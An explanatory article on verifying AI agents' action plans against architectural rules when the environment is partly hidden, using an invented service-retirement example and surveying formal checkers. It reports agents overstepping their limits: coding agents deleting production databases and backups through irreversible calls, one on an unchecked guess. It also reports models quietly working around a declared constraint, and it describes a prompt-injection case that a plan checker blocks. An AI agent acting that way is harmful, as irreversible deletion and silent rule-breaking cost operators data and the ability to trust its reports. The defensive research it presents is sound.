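# Checking AI agents' action plans against declared architectural constraints when the environment is only partly visible

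## What is being checked, and how much the checker can see

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools to read files, run commands, query databases and send requests to other programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent then plans and acts with much less human oversight or assistance. The US standards agency NIST, in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, describes agents as able to take autonomous actions that affect real systems. Because some of those actions are hard to undo, researchers have begun to place a separate program, the checker, between the agent and its tools. The checker compares the proposed actions with rules that the operator has declared and returns a verdict of pass, violation or unknown.

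An architectural constraint is a declared rule about how the parts of a system may connect, who may access them, or in what order they may change, such as "Only the payment service may read the card database". Much of the recent work on checkers for agents deals with business policies, such as when an airline may cancel a booking. The same logic applies to architectural constraints, but they probably depend more on facts that no single database holds, such as which service calls which. A checker that lacks some of those facts can still return "pass", and it is not obvious how far that result can be trusted.

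### Calls, plans, states and traces

The smallest thing a checker looks at is a tool call. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a checker written in the proof language Lean, defines a tool call as a tool paired with its arguments, for example "delete" and "report-v1". An action plan is the sequence of tool calls an agent proposes. Plans may branch. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that verifies plans before they run, represents a plan as a graph whose edges carry conditions. In its airline example, the agent looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, cancels if the answer is 24 or less and refuses otherwise. Nobody can tell in advance which branch will run, because that depends on the result of an earlier call.

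Each tool has a contract with a precondition (what must hold before the call) and a postcondition (what must hold after it). For example, a payment tool's precondition may be that the amount is positive, and its postcondition that it returns a confirmation number. When the agent acts, the calls, their arguments and their results form a trace.

The state is everything in the environment that could matter at a given moment, but papers differ on what it includes. *ProgAgent* (2026) includes databases, workspace files and executable tools. *CoVe* (2026) adds the user's hidden intent, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) adds the actual implementation of every tool and the running health of every service. All three papers use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the agent receives only an observation, some portion or reflection of the state, and uses it to choose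 its next action.

The model has one observer, but a system with a checker has two, and their views may differ. In LeanGuard, the checker takes its own snapshot of the backend database and treats the agent's call as untrusted, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has already agreed. The snapshot may contain data that the agent has not seen. In other systems, the agent may have read a configuration file that the checker never opens.

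Some rules concern only the trace, and these are much easier to check. One of He and colleagues' airline rules requires every call to cancel a reservation to come after a call that asked whether any flight on that reservation had been flown and returned the answer that none had. If every call passes through the checker, it can decide this from its own log. But the airline cares about whether a flight has actually been flown, so the rule about calls is only as reliable as the tool's answer.

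### The running example

The following example is invented. A company runs a service called report-v1 and has built a replacement, report-v2. An agent with the task of retiring the old service proposes this plan:

1. Export report-v1's data to an archive.
2. Switch traffic to report-v2.
3. Delete report-v1.
4. Read the service list back.

The company has declared four constraints:

- **R1:** only listed components may write to the archive.
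- **R2:** a verified backup precedes every deletion.
- **R3:** no deletion of a component while another component calls it.
- **R4:** customer data stays in the EU zone.

The company runs six services that are not in the plan. Four of them report which services they call, and none calls report-v1. The other two, billing and mailer, do not report their calls.

Each rule requires different facts. For R1, the checker needs to know which writers are permitted and which component performs the export. R2 mostly concerns the order of steps, which a trace can show if "verified" refers to a call that returns a result. R3 depends on what every other component in the company is doing at the moment of step 3, and the plan contains no information about that. R4 depends on where the archive is physically located, which is determined by the hosting provider's settings.

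### The question, with and without the full state

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), considers an agent that receives a task and a history of observations and generates a plan π. The checker has to determine whether π satisfies φ, written π ⊨ φ, where φ is a safety property in some formal language. Under the review's definition, a plan satisfies a property if the execution it induces does.

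That formula mentions no starting state, and it can afford to leave it out only if the plan induces a single execution. Usually it does not. Deleting report-v1 is harmless in a company where nobody calls it and breaks R3 in a company where mailer does, and the plan is the same text in both. So it helps to write the state in. Let run(π, s) be the sequence of actions and intermediate states that results from executing π from state s. If the checker knows s, the question is:

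run(π, s) ⊨ φ ?

*Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023) uses Sudoku as its example of full visibility, because the player can see the whole puzzle and apply the rules after each move. Its contrasting example is the driving rule to keep three seconds behind the car in front. Without an instrument that shows this distance, the driver has to keep looking and estimating just to find out whether he is complying. Some newer cars do have such an instrument, so how easy a rule is to check depends on the available instruments as much as on the rule. The paper discusses constraints in general, from manners to traffic law, but this point fits software well.

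Now suppose that the checker has only an observation o. Let B(o) be the set of possible states, meaning all states consistent with o. The question becomes:

for every s in B(o): run(π, s) ⊨ φ ?

The same condition appears in research on automated planning. Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, define a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that, from every possible initial state, meets each action's precondition when that action is taken and reaches the goal at the end. Their definition becomes the one above if the goal is replaced with a constraint that is checked in the intermediate states as well as the final one. Their actions are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in the initial state. Real tools can time out or fail halfway, so the condition must then also cover every possible outcome of each call.

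The set of possible states changes as a plan proceeds. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes the usual way to track it. After an action, the new set contains every state that could result from taking that action in any state in the old set. An observation then removes the states that are inconsistent with it. An action can be applied only if it is applicable in every state in the set.

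The checker returns "pass" if the plan satisfies the rule from every possible state, "violation" if it satisfies the rule from none of them, and "unknown" if it satisfies the rule from some but not others.

The same records can give different verdicts on R3, depending on how the checker treats unrecorded calls. The records don't show whether billing or mailer calls report-v1, which leaves four possible combinations, and R3 holds only in the one where neither does. If the checker assumes that an unrecorded call does not happen (the closed-world assumption), it discards the other three combinations and the plan passes. Without that assumption, all four remain possible, and the only correct verdict is "unknown". Nothing in the plan changes this. The switch in step 2 would not move a service that addresses report-v1 directly, and step 4 reads the service list only after the deletion, when it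 can confirm that report-v1 is gone but is too late to protect anything that was using it.

Counting three bad combinations out of four ignores how likely each one is, and billing and mailer may be very unlikely to call an old reporting service. A partially observable Markov decision process can attach probabilities to states, and a planner can use them to keep the expected number of violations low. But a limit on an average permits individual violations, and the deletion happens once. For this reason, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) uses weights to guide the choice among recovery actions, but applies a hard check to every state that remains possible, however small its weight.

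The hard check has its own weakness, because the condition "for every possible state" depends entirely on somebody's assumptions about which states are possible. If B(o) includes a state in which the service list is forged and every log is wrong, hardly any plan will pass. If it leaves out a state that does occur, the checker may pass a plan that breaks a rule.

Sometimes no fixed sequence of actions meets the condition. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) repeats an example about a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows the window is closed but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no sequence of actions chosen in advance works in both cases. The robot has to look first, then flip the lock only if the window is unlocked. The company is in a similar position with report-v1, since no rearrangement of the four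 steps will reveal what mailer does.

### Sound and complete

A checker is sound if it never passes a plan that violates the constraints (a false pass), and complete if it never blocks a plan that respects them (a false block). Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that blocks every plan is sound and one that passes every plan is complete.

Under partial observability, no checker can guarantee that it avoids both false passes and false blocks with respect to the actual state. Suppose that in one version of the company neither silent service calls report-v1, and in a second version mailer does. The records are the same in both, so a checker that works from them must treat the plan the same way in both. If it lets the plan through, that is a false pass in the second version, and if it stops the plan, whether as a "violation" or an "unknown", that is a false block in the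 first. The checker needs more evidence to tell the two versions apart, because better reasoning about the same records cannot do it.

A checker can still aim for completeness relative to its evidence, which means passing every plan that satisfies the rules from all possible states. Even this takes a lot of computation. With n open yes-or-no facts there can be 2ⁿ possible states, and Palacios and Geffner note that verifying a conformant plan remains computationally hard even when the plan is short. A common shortcut is to keep a table that marks each single fact as true, false or unknown. Checking a plan against this table is fast and sound, but the table loses "either–or" knowledge. Suppose the records show that the archive is in Dublin or Frankfurt, but not which. R4 holds either way. The table lists each location only as unknown, so the checker cannot conclude that the data stays in the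 EU, and it stops the plan even though the original evidence was enough to pass it.

Soundness can also mean that an allowed call satisfies the policy given the checker's evidence or, more strongly, that it satisfies the policy in the actual environment. Sankar and colleagues prove the weaker claim for LeanGuard. To extend it to the environment, they add two conditions: the observations must faithfully reflect the true state, and every consequential call must pass through the monitor. He and colleagues likewise make Soteria's guarantee depend on tool contracts that describe the tools correctly. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts if they disagree, but the postcondition covers only inputs and outputs, so a wrong answer in the right form could still get through. Both proofs show that the verdict is correct given the evidence, but they assume that the evidence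 matches the environment, which is the assumption in doubt for R3.

### How facts stay hidden

The simplest case is a fact that nobody recorded. Billing and mailer report nothing, so the company has no entry to consult, right or wrong. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a similar real case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. In February 2026 he let a coding agent deploy a website with Terraform, which records the infrastructure it manages in a state file and uses that file to work out what to change. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one had no record of the servers already running and began to create everything a second time.

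A record can also be out of date. If the four reporting services sent their lists of calls last night, the lists do not include a connection that someone added this morning. For this reason, LeanGuard attaches a revision number to each snapshot of the backend, so that a customer's approval applies to one version of the data.

Other facts do not exist yet when the plan is checked. Before step 1 there is no backup, so there is no fact about whether it is sound. A checker that examines the plan in advance can establish at most that a verification step comes before the deletion and that the plan stops before the deletion if verification fails.

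Other facts exist and are current, but only someone else can see them. In research on tool-using agents, the usual example is the user's intent. Grigorev's story contains a more concrete one. After the agent deleted his production database, the automated snapshots were also missing from his console, and he could not tell whether they had been deleted or were just hidden from him. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

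The last way is misperception, in which the information is available but the observer takes it for something else. This is how Grigorev lost the database. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but his own timeline shows a second error between that mistake and the loss. He had fetched the old Terraform archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the older one. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command to remove the duplicates, but the older file described the real platform.

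Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a seemingly similar case from April 2026, in which an agent at PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the test and production environments shared the storage volume. The agent produced this explanation when the founder asked for one, so it is weak evidence of what went on inside the system, but whether the environments shared a volume is the kind of fact that R2 and R3 depend on. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) says that language models often fail this way when a critical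 precondition is out of view. Its remedy is to let the system commit to a plan only on grounded evidence, never on the model's own prediction.

A working checker is built in roughly the order in which these difficulties arise. First, someone writes the rules so that a program can decide whether a plan satisfies them. Before the plan runs, the checker goes through it, collects the facts that the rules mention and applies a policy for any that are missing. The remaining steps are responding to an "unknown" verdict, monitoring the plan as it runs and testing the checker itself.

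## Writing the constraints in a form a machine can decide

The company's third constraint, R3, forbids deleting a component while another component calls it. An engineer can act on that sentence, but a program cannot until someone defines which tool calls count as deletions, which things count as components, and what "calls" means. "Calls" might mean that a request is in progress, or that a connection exists, even one that carries a single request on the first of every month. On the first reading, the agent may delete report-v1 whenever no request to it is in progress.

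### What decides a rule

*ContextCov* (2026), a tool that turns the instruction files of coding agents into executable checks, separates two kinds of architectural constraint. A program can verify some of them from file paths and a dependency graph (a map of which parts use which). Others concern the intent of the code, and for those the tool asks a language model, which can issue a warning. The constraints that a program can decide differ in what the checker has to look at:

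| What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The arguments of one call | No delete command may contain a wildcard |
| The current state | Nobody restarts a service during its backup |
| The order of events | R2: a verified backup precedes every deletion |
| The origin of a value | R4: customer data stays in the EU zone |
| Whether a later action follows | The agent revokes every temporary permission before it finishes |
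| The whole dependency graph | R3; no service reaches the card database through any chain of calls |

R1 belongs mostly in the first row. Many rules need more than one row. R4, for example, also depends on the current state, which includes the archive's location. R3 concerns only the connections into one component, but it is in the last row because any other component could connect to that one.

### The four rules as formulas

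In the formulas below, do(i, e) means that the i-th action in the trace is e, and sᵢ is the state just before that action. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", → "if … then", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ∈ "is a member of".

**R1:** ∀i ∀c [ do(i, write(c, archive)) → c ∈ W ]

Whenever a component c writes to the archive, c is in W, the operator's list of permitted writers.

**R2:** ∀i ∀x [ do(i, delete(x)) → ∃j ∃b ( j < i ∧ do(j, verify(b)) ∧ result(j) = ok ∧ source(b) = x ) ]

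R2 requires that whenever the agent deletes a component x, some earlier action j tested a backup b of x and the test succeeded. The agent's plan contains no such test, because step 1 exports the data but no later step examines the copy. If the trace begins at step 1, the plan violates R2, and the agent has to add a test of the copy between steps 1 and 3.

**R3:** ∀i ∀x [ do(i, delete(x)) → ¬∃y ( y ≠ x ∧ calls(y, x, sᵢ) ) ]

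The agent may delete x only if no other component y has a connection to x in sᵢ, the state just before the deletion. The predicate calls(y, x, sᵢ) covers any configured connection, even when no request is in progress, so it includes the monthly job.

**R4:** ∀i ∀v ∀l [ do(i, store(v, l)) ∧ from(v, customer) → zone(l, sᵢ) = EU ]

Whenever an action stores data v at location l, and v is customer data or comes from it, l is in the EU zone.

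The effect of a missing record depends on whether a rule requires something to exist or not to exist. R2 requires that a successful test of the right backup exist. If the record of that test is missing, the checker may stop a good plan, but the gap cannot make a bad plan pass. R3 requires that something not exist, so under the closed-world assumption a missing record can let a bad plan pass. A rule writer can spot this risk before any plan arrives by looking for "there is no" in the formula.

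Someone also has to map the formulas to the company's real tools, which may delete components without being called "delete". The Terraform command that destroyed Grigorev's platform does not have to name any components. It acts on whatever the state file lists, so a checker would have to read that file to work out what the command would delete. Setting the number of running copies of report-v1 to zero also deletes it as far as its callers are concerned. If the mapping does not count that call as a deletion, R2 and R3 never apply to it and the plan passes both.

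### Languages for rules

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers one of the simplest notations for agents. Each rule has a trigger (an event, such as a bank transfer), a check (conditions that must hold for the rule to apply) and an enforcement (what happens then). The introductory example fires before a transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, prompts the user to confirm. R1 fits this pattern well. The trigger is a write to the archive, the check is that the writer is not on the list, and the enforcement is to stop. R2 fits badly because the grammar has no operator that relates one event to an earlier one. A programmer could put the search for a backup in a function that the check calls, but a person reading the rule would then see only the function's name.

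Temporal logic supplies operators for order. Dantas and colleagues found it in 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed, more than any other formalism. Because plans end, researchers usually work with the version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives its grammar: a formula combines yes-or-no propositions with "not", "and", X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Two common abbreviations are F ("now or at some later step") and G ("at every step"). *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) adds operators that look backwards, among them "once", abbreviated here as O. For report-v1 alone, R2 becomes:

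G( delete_v1 → O verified_v1 )

At every step, if the agent is deleting report-v1, a test of its backup must already have succeeded. The rule about temporary permissions becomes G( grant → F revoke ). On a finite trace, the revocation must happen by the end of the trace, so a monitor cannot yet report a violation if a permission is still open halfway through.

*Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) explains that every formula in this logic has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. An automaton for the R2 formula needs three states: no successful test yet, successful test done, and rule broken. The checker updates the state as each action arrives and doesn't need to store the trace. However, the logic has no variables, so R2 needs a separate formula for each of the company's eight services, and R3 needs a separate proposition for each of the 56 ordered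 pairs of services. Both numbers grow with every new service.

First-order formulas, the form used above for R1 to R4, keep the variables. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a rule language with the predicates "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". The system translates the rules into first-order logic, and an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, tests each proposed call against the trace. One rule for a shop's customer service lets the agent read an order's details only if it has already successfully looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. The order number links the proposed call to the ownership test because it appears in both. R2 needs the same kind of link between the backup and the component.

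Chains of unknown length cause trouble for first-order logic. No first-order formula that uses only "x calls y" can express "x reaches y through some chain of calls", because the chain may have any number of links. Datalog, a database language made of if–then rules that may refer to themselves, needs two lines:

reaches(x, y) if calls(x, y)
reaches(x, z) if calls(x, y) and reaches(y, z)

The from(v, customer) in R4 has the same structure, since an export may come from a table that itself came from a table of customer records. Datalog in its usual form makes the closed-world assumption, which is dangerous for R3.

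An ontology formally describes categories and how the things in them relate, for example that Frankfurt is in Germany and Germany is in the EU. From these two facts a reasoner can derive that an archive in Frankfurt satisfies R4, although no record links that archive to the EU. An ontology language that is expressive enough, such as OWL, can also handle the "Dublin or Frankfurt" case, which the table of single facts could not. OWL also treats unrecorded statements as unknown rather than false. However, it has no operators for the order of events, so R2 would be awkward to write in it. A practical checker will probably combine languages, using first-order formulas for the rules and Datalog or an ontology to define predicates such as "from" and "zone".

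### What software engineers already check

In 1995, Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced the reflexion model, which compares a declared architecture with real code. An engineer draws the components and the dependencies they expect between them, then maps source files to components. A tool extracts the actual dependencies from the source code. The comparison sorts the dependencies into convergences (expected and found), divergences (found but not expected) and absences (expected but not found). An unexpected call from mailer to report-v1 would appear as a divergence if the tool can extract it.

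Dependency-rule tests are a more recent practice. A developer writes a rule such as "no service file may import another service file", and a tool such as ArchUnit runs it with the project's other tests. These tools do not find every dependency. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ten checkers reported, on average, 77% of the dependencies in the test code. The service-file rule is another of the "there is no" type, and a pass covers only the dependencies the tool can find.

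Ghimire and Damian collected context files, the plain-text instructions that developers write for a coding agent to load at the start of each session, from 3,346 open-source projects. They found 184 dependency rules that a program could check. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, usually because of older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. So a declared constraint may describe an architecture the team wants but does not yet have. Operators should run a checker on the existing system before using it on an agent's plans. Otherwise it will block harmless plans because of violations that were already there.

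The same study compared how often agents and people broke declared rules in 7,480 commits (saved changes to the code). Commits with visible traces of an agent broke rules in 0.29% of cases and other commits in 0.16%, but with only 14 breaks in total, the difference could be chance. Agents also leave no trace in some commits, which would be counted with the others and make the comparison less reliable.

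In a controlled experiment reported in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models build a small task-management system from one architecture, described in five formats ranging from plain prose to typed contracts with ArchUnit-style rules, for a total of 90 trials. One rule forbade services to call each other directly, which conflicted with a requirement for notifications. When somebody comments on a task, the notification needs the name of the person assigned to it, but the comment service may not ask the task service. In some trials, the models passed the information through the permitted channel. The automated check found no violations in any of Claude Sonnet 4.6's prose trials, yet Canedo's notes on the prose trials include "silent constraint violation" among the workarounds. Across the experiment, the automated results correlated only weakly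 (r = 0.21) with the constraint scores from a language model that judged the code. Each combination of model and format had only three trials, so the rankings of formats are uncertain, but the disagreement between the two kinds of check is a reason not to rely on either alone.

A language model used as the checker has trouble with the same cases that a dependency graph can't handle. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested several models on the recorded design decisions of 109 open-source projects. The best exceeded 90% accuracy overall, mostly on decisions that were explicit and visible in the code. The models had difficulty distinguishing "no evidence" from "non-compliance", and they also had trouble with decisions about infrastructure and with context outside the code. R3 and R4 both depend on facts of that kind.

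### From prose to formulas

Most constraints begin as prose, and companies increasingly let a language model draft the formulas, a step researchers call autoformalization. Dantas and colleagues consider this step the bottleneck. They point mainly to a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, preserved the original meaning.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of text and PDDL. The texts describe toy problems of stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To judge a translation from text to PDDL, the benchmark converts it and the reference version into graphs, adds whatever the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match. GPT-4o was right in 24.8% of cases without extra training, and Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, was right in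 34.2% after training on the benchmark's examples.

Those numbers transfer poorly to R1 to R4 because the models date from 2024 and their task was to describe a starting position and a goal rather than write a constraint. Many of the errors came from declaring types for objects in a domain that did not use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored that mistake. The more durable finding is the gap between valid translations and correct ones. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only about a quarter were correct. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, report a similar gap for temporal logic on more than 200,000 requirements: 86% of their system's formulas could each be satisfied by at least one trace, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows how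 small such an error can be, with an example in which "greater than" becomes "less than" and the formula remains valid and satisfiable.

Rules can also be too narrow. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for robotic agents. Of the actions those rules flagged as hazardous, 95.56% were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 70.96% of the hazards, so the other 29% would be false passes in a checker.

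People can also mistranslate a rule. In Kamath and colleagues' shop example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card" in the user's account. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula does not check whether the card exists or belongs to the user. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks this, a refund to someone else's gift card would pass.

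*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, published by An, Bayless and colleagues in November 2025, describes a commercial Amazon service that translates a policy document into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. A language model translates the document piece by piece, and the system merges the pieces, unifying variables that mean the same thing. Experts can then examine the result using a linter that looks for contradictory rules and unused variables, templates that turn each formula back into structured English, and test cases generated by a solver. When an answer arrives, several language models translate it independently, and a solver compares their versions. By default, the system gives no verdict on a claim unless all the translations support it.

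In the strictest setting, the service reached 99.4% soundness on a test set of questions about policies. The paper defines soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, including the many in which the system approves nothing. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, and that figure is more informative than the 99.4% for an operator deciding how far to trust an approval. The service also approved only 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval. Without the redundant translations, it approved 28.0% of them, but 27 of its approvals were wrong.

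In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a test that needs no reference answer. A model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into prose and formalizes that prose again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, there is an error in at least one of the three steps. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the formalization is correct, because a condition missing from the first formula can also be missing from the prose, and the second formula will then match the first.

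### A procedure, tried on R2

Suppose that a model drafts R2 and leaves out its last condition, source(b) = x:

∀i ∀x [ do(i, delete(x)) → ∃j ∃b ( j < i ∧ do(j, verify(b)) ∧ result(j) = ok ) ]

A verified backup of any component satisfies this draft rule, even though the rule matches the company's wording, "a verified backup precedes every deletion". If told that its plan lacks a verification, the agent could switch traffic to report-v2, test report-v2's backup, and then delete report-v1. The draft rule would pass this plan, and if the untested export turned out to be corrupt, report-v1's data would be lost.

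The faulty R2 passes all three automatic checks that *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes for a draft. A solver tests whether each rule's condition can occur, whether anything can violate the rule, and whether all the rules can hold together. These checks do catch rules that never apply and sets of rules that contradict themselves, and they take little enough computation to run every time.

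The next step is to compare each clause of the formula with the prose. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) supports this by having a language model link each part of a formula to the words it came from. For R2, "precedes" corresponds to j < i, and "verified" to the successful result. No word in the company's sentence corresponds to source(b) = x, because its writer assumed the backup would be of the thing being deleted. A reviewer therefore also has to check what ties each variable to the others, which in this draft would show that nothing ties b to x.

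Reviewers may find it easier to judge what a rule allows than to read its formula. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave people a readable description of the requests an access policy permits. In their user study, accuracy in reviewing policy changes rose from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task.

Then come the tests. Each rule needs at least one trace that must pass and one that must fail, and the choice of the failing trace matters:

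| Trace | Correct R2 | Draft R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test report-v1's backup (ok), delete report-v1 | pass | pass |
| Delete report-v1 with no backup | violation | violation |
| Delete report-v1, then test its backup (ok) | violation | violation |
| Test report-v1's backup (fails), delete report-v1 | violation | violation |
| Test report-v2's backup (ok), delete report-v1 | violation | **pass** |

The slip shows up only in the last row, where the trace differs from the passing one in a single argument. Testing only the obvious failure, a deletion with no backup, would miss it. A good set of tests therefore starts from a trace that must pass and breaks one condition at a time (the order, the result, the component).

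Finally, the rule writer lists what the formulas leave out and gives the list to whoever will read the verdicts. Even the correct R2 accepts a backup from last year. It also accepts the agent's plan to export the data before switching traffic, so the archive misses anything report-v1 stores between those two steps. "Verified" could mean that a checksum matched or somebody restored the data and opened it. R3 covers only the company's own components, so a customer's script that calls report-v1 from outside does not count. R4 covers only where data is stored, so an export that passes through a server outside the EU on its way to Frankfurt satisfies it.

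## Checking the whole plan before the first action

A checker that reads the whole plan in advance can find a mistake before the agent acts. Suppose that deleting report-v1 breaks a rule. A checker that looks at one call at a time stops the agent only after it has exported the data and switched the traffic, which leaves somebody to deal with a half-finished migration. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a security team whose policy requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. An agent plans to analyze an alert at length and then isolate the computer, with no approval step. If the check happens only at the last call, the agent has already run the whole analysis.

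Checking in advance also suits rules about what must happen later. One rule in the tests of Soteria requires the agent to read every file back after writing it. When the agent proposes the write, a monitor cannot determine whether the read will follow, but a checker that has the plan can look for the read on every path.

### Plan formats

What a checker can prove depends on how the plan is written.

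| Format | What a checker can prove before the first call |
|---|---|
| Prose | Nothing directly, though a language model can give an opinion |
| Flat list of calls | Rules on order and fixed arguments, for that one sequence |
| PDDL plan | Every action is applicable and the plan reaches its goal, given a formal description of the actions and the starting state |
| Program | Rules on the order of calls and the origin of values, for every path |
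| Graph with guarded branches | The same, plus rules on the values that tools return |

Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which is a flat list. For report-v1, a flat list can include a test of the backup before the deletion, but it cannot make the deletion depend on the result. Adding a question to mailer has the same problem, because the deletion follows whatever the answer is.

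With PDDL, a language model can leave the planning to another program. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models turn a request into a PDDL description of the actions, the starting state and the goal. A conventional planner searches for a plan, and the models use error logs from a validation tool to repair the description. On four sets of long planning puzzles, GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7.3% and 49.3% of the problems. With the planner, it solved 90% of one set and all of the other three. Gemini 3 Flash alone solved about 97% or more of each set, and the planner made almost no difference. Neither model gained much on scheduling tasks, and GPT-5.4's success at planning meetings fell from 85.3% to 81.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

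The planner guarantees that a plan is correct only for the description it receives. Classical PDDL makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the description as false. If the description omits a connection from mailer to report-v1, the planner can return a plan that deletes report-v1, even though the plan is valid for that description.

### A model's verdict and a solver's verdict

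Prose plans are the easiest for people to write but the hardest to check. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that runs plans written in ordinary language with a few control keywords, such as IF, GOTO and FORALL. The platform checks the output of each step instead of verifying the plan in advance. A language model first derives a list of constraints from the task. For each step, one model call determines whether the output needs checking, and another selects the relevant constraints. For each selected constraint, one call generates an argument about whether the output violates it, and another uses that argument to reach a verdict.

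The platform uses separate calls for the argument and the verdict because a single call sometimes reported a violation that contradicted its own reasoning. It keeps the original task out of the judge's prompt because a model that sees the task may start solving it instead of checking the constraint. If a step keeps failing, a fallback call produces an output, and the plan continues without further checks.

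The checks help on average. With GPT-4o on 1,000 calendar problems, 81.1% of RunAgent's answers matched the reference with constraint checking and 75.4% without it. Srivastava and colleagues then reviewed the mismatches by hand and found that some were valid alternatives, which raised the accuracy to 86.2%. About one answer in seven was still wrong, which may be acceptable for scheduling meetings. In those cases, either the checks missed the mistake or the answer came from the unchecked fallback.

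A solver checks whether the formulas that describe the plan imply the formula for the rule. If it finds a proof, the rule holds on every path those formulas describe. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, the agent can use that path to repair the plan. The solver may also run out of time, so failing to find a proof doesn't always mean that the plan breaks the rule.

### VeriPlan and the flat plan

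*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, to everyday plans such as cooking dinner. GPT-4 writes a flat plan. It also extracts rules from the user's request, fits each one to a template in temporal logic, and translates the rules and the plan into the language of PRISM, the model checker. Users confirm or reject the rules after reading them in prose. PRISM then identifies which rules the plan breaks, and GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in total.

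A flat plan has only one path, so the model checker has little to do, and most of the risk lies in the steps around it. Users confirm the rules but not GPT-4's translation of the plan. The templates can also contain errors. One is meant to say that nobody may brown the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed:

G( ¬brown U mix )

The part in brackets already expresses this. The G in front requires it to hold at every step, including the step where the browning happens. At that step, it holds only if somebody is mixing at the same moment, so a plan that mixes first and browns afterwards breaks the formula. If R2 were written the same way, it would reject every plan that tests a backup and then deletes the component.

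VeriPlan also lets users set how strict each rule is. If a plan breaks a soft rule, the system still accepts it and notifies the user. The checker tests only a sample of the rules, and the softer a rule is, the less likely it is to be in the sample. A plan may therefore pass without being checked against a particular rule. Skipping the check makes sense for a preference about when to play tennis but not for R3, because the deletion cannot be undone.

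Twelve people tried the system and rated its performance and usefulness higher than those of the language model alone. The questionnaires measured their impressions, not how many plans followed the rules. In a version without the rule translator, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it.

### Programs as plans

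CaMeLoT checks plans written in a restricted form of Python. It builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take control of an agent. In CaMeL, one model writes the program from the user's request alone, so the whole program exists before any tool runs. A second model, which has no tools, extracts data from untrusted content.

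CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states and labels each state with the tools called so far and the origin of each value. The model checker nuXmv then tests the rules on every path. In one example, the program reads messages from a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. The address inherits the least trusted origin among its inputs. If a rule allows messages only to trusted recipients, the checker rejects the plan before the program reads the channel. It also returns the path that breaks the rule. The system describes this path in words and gives the description to the planning model so it can repair the plan.

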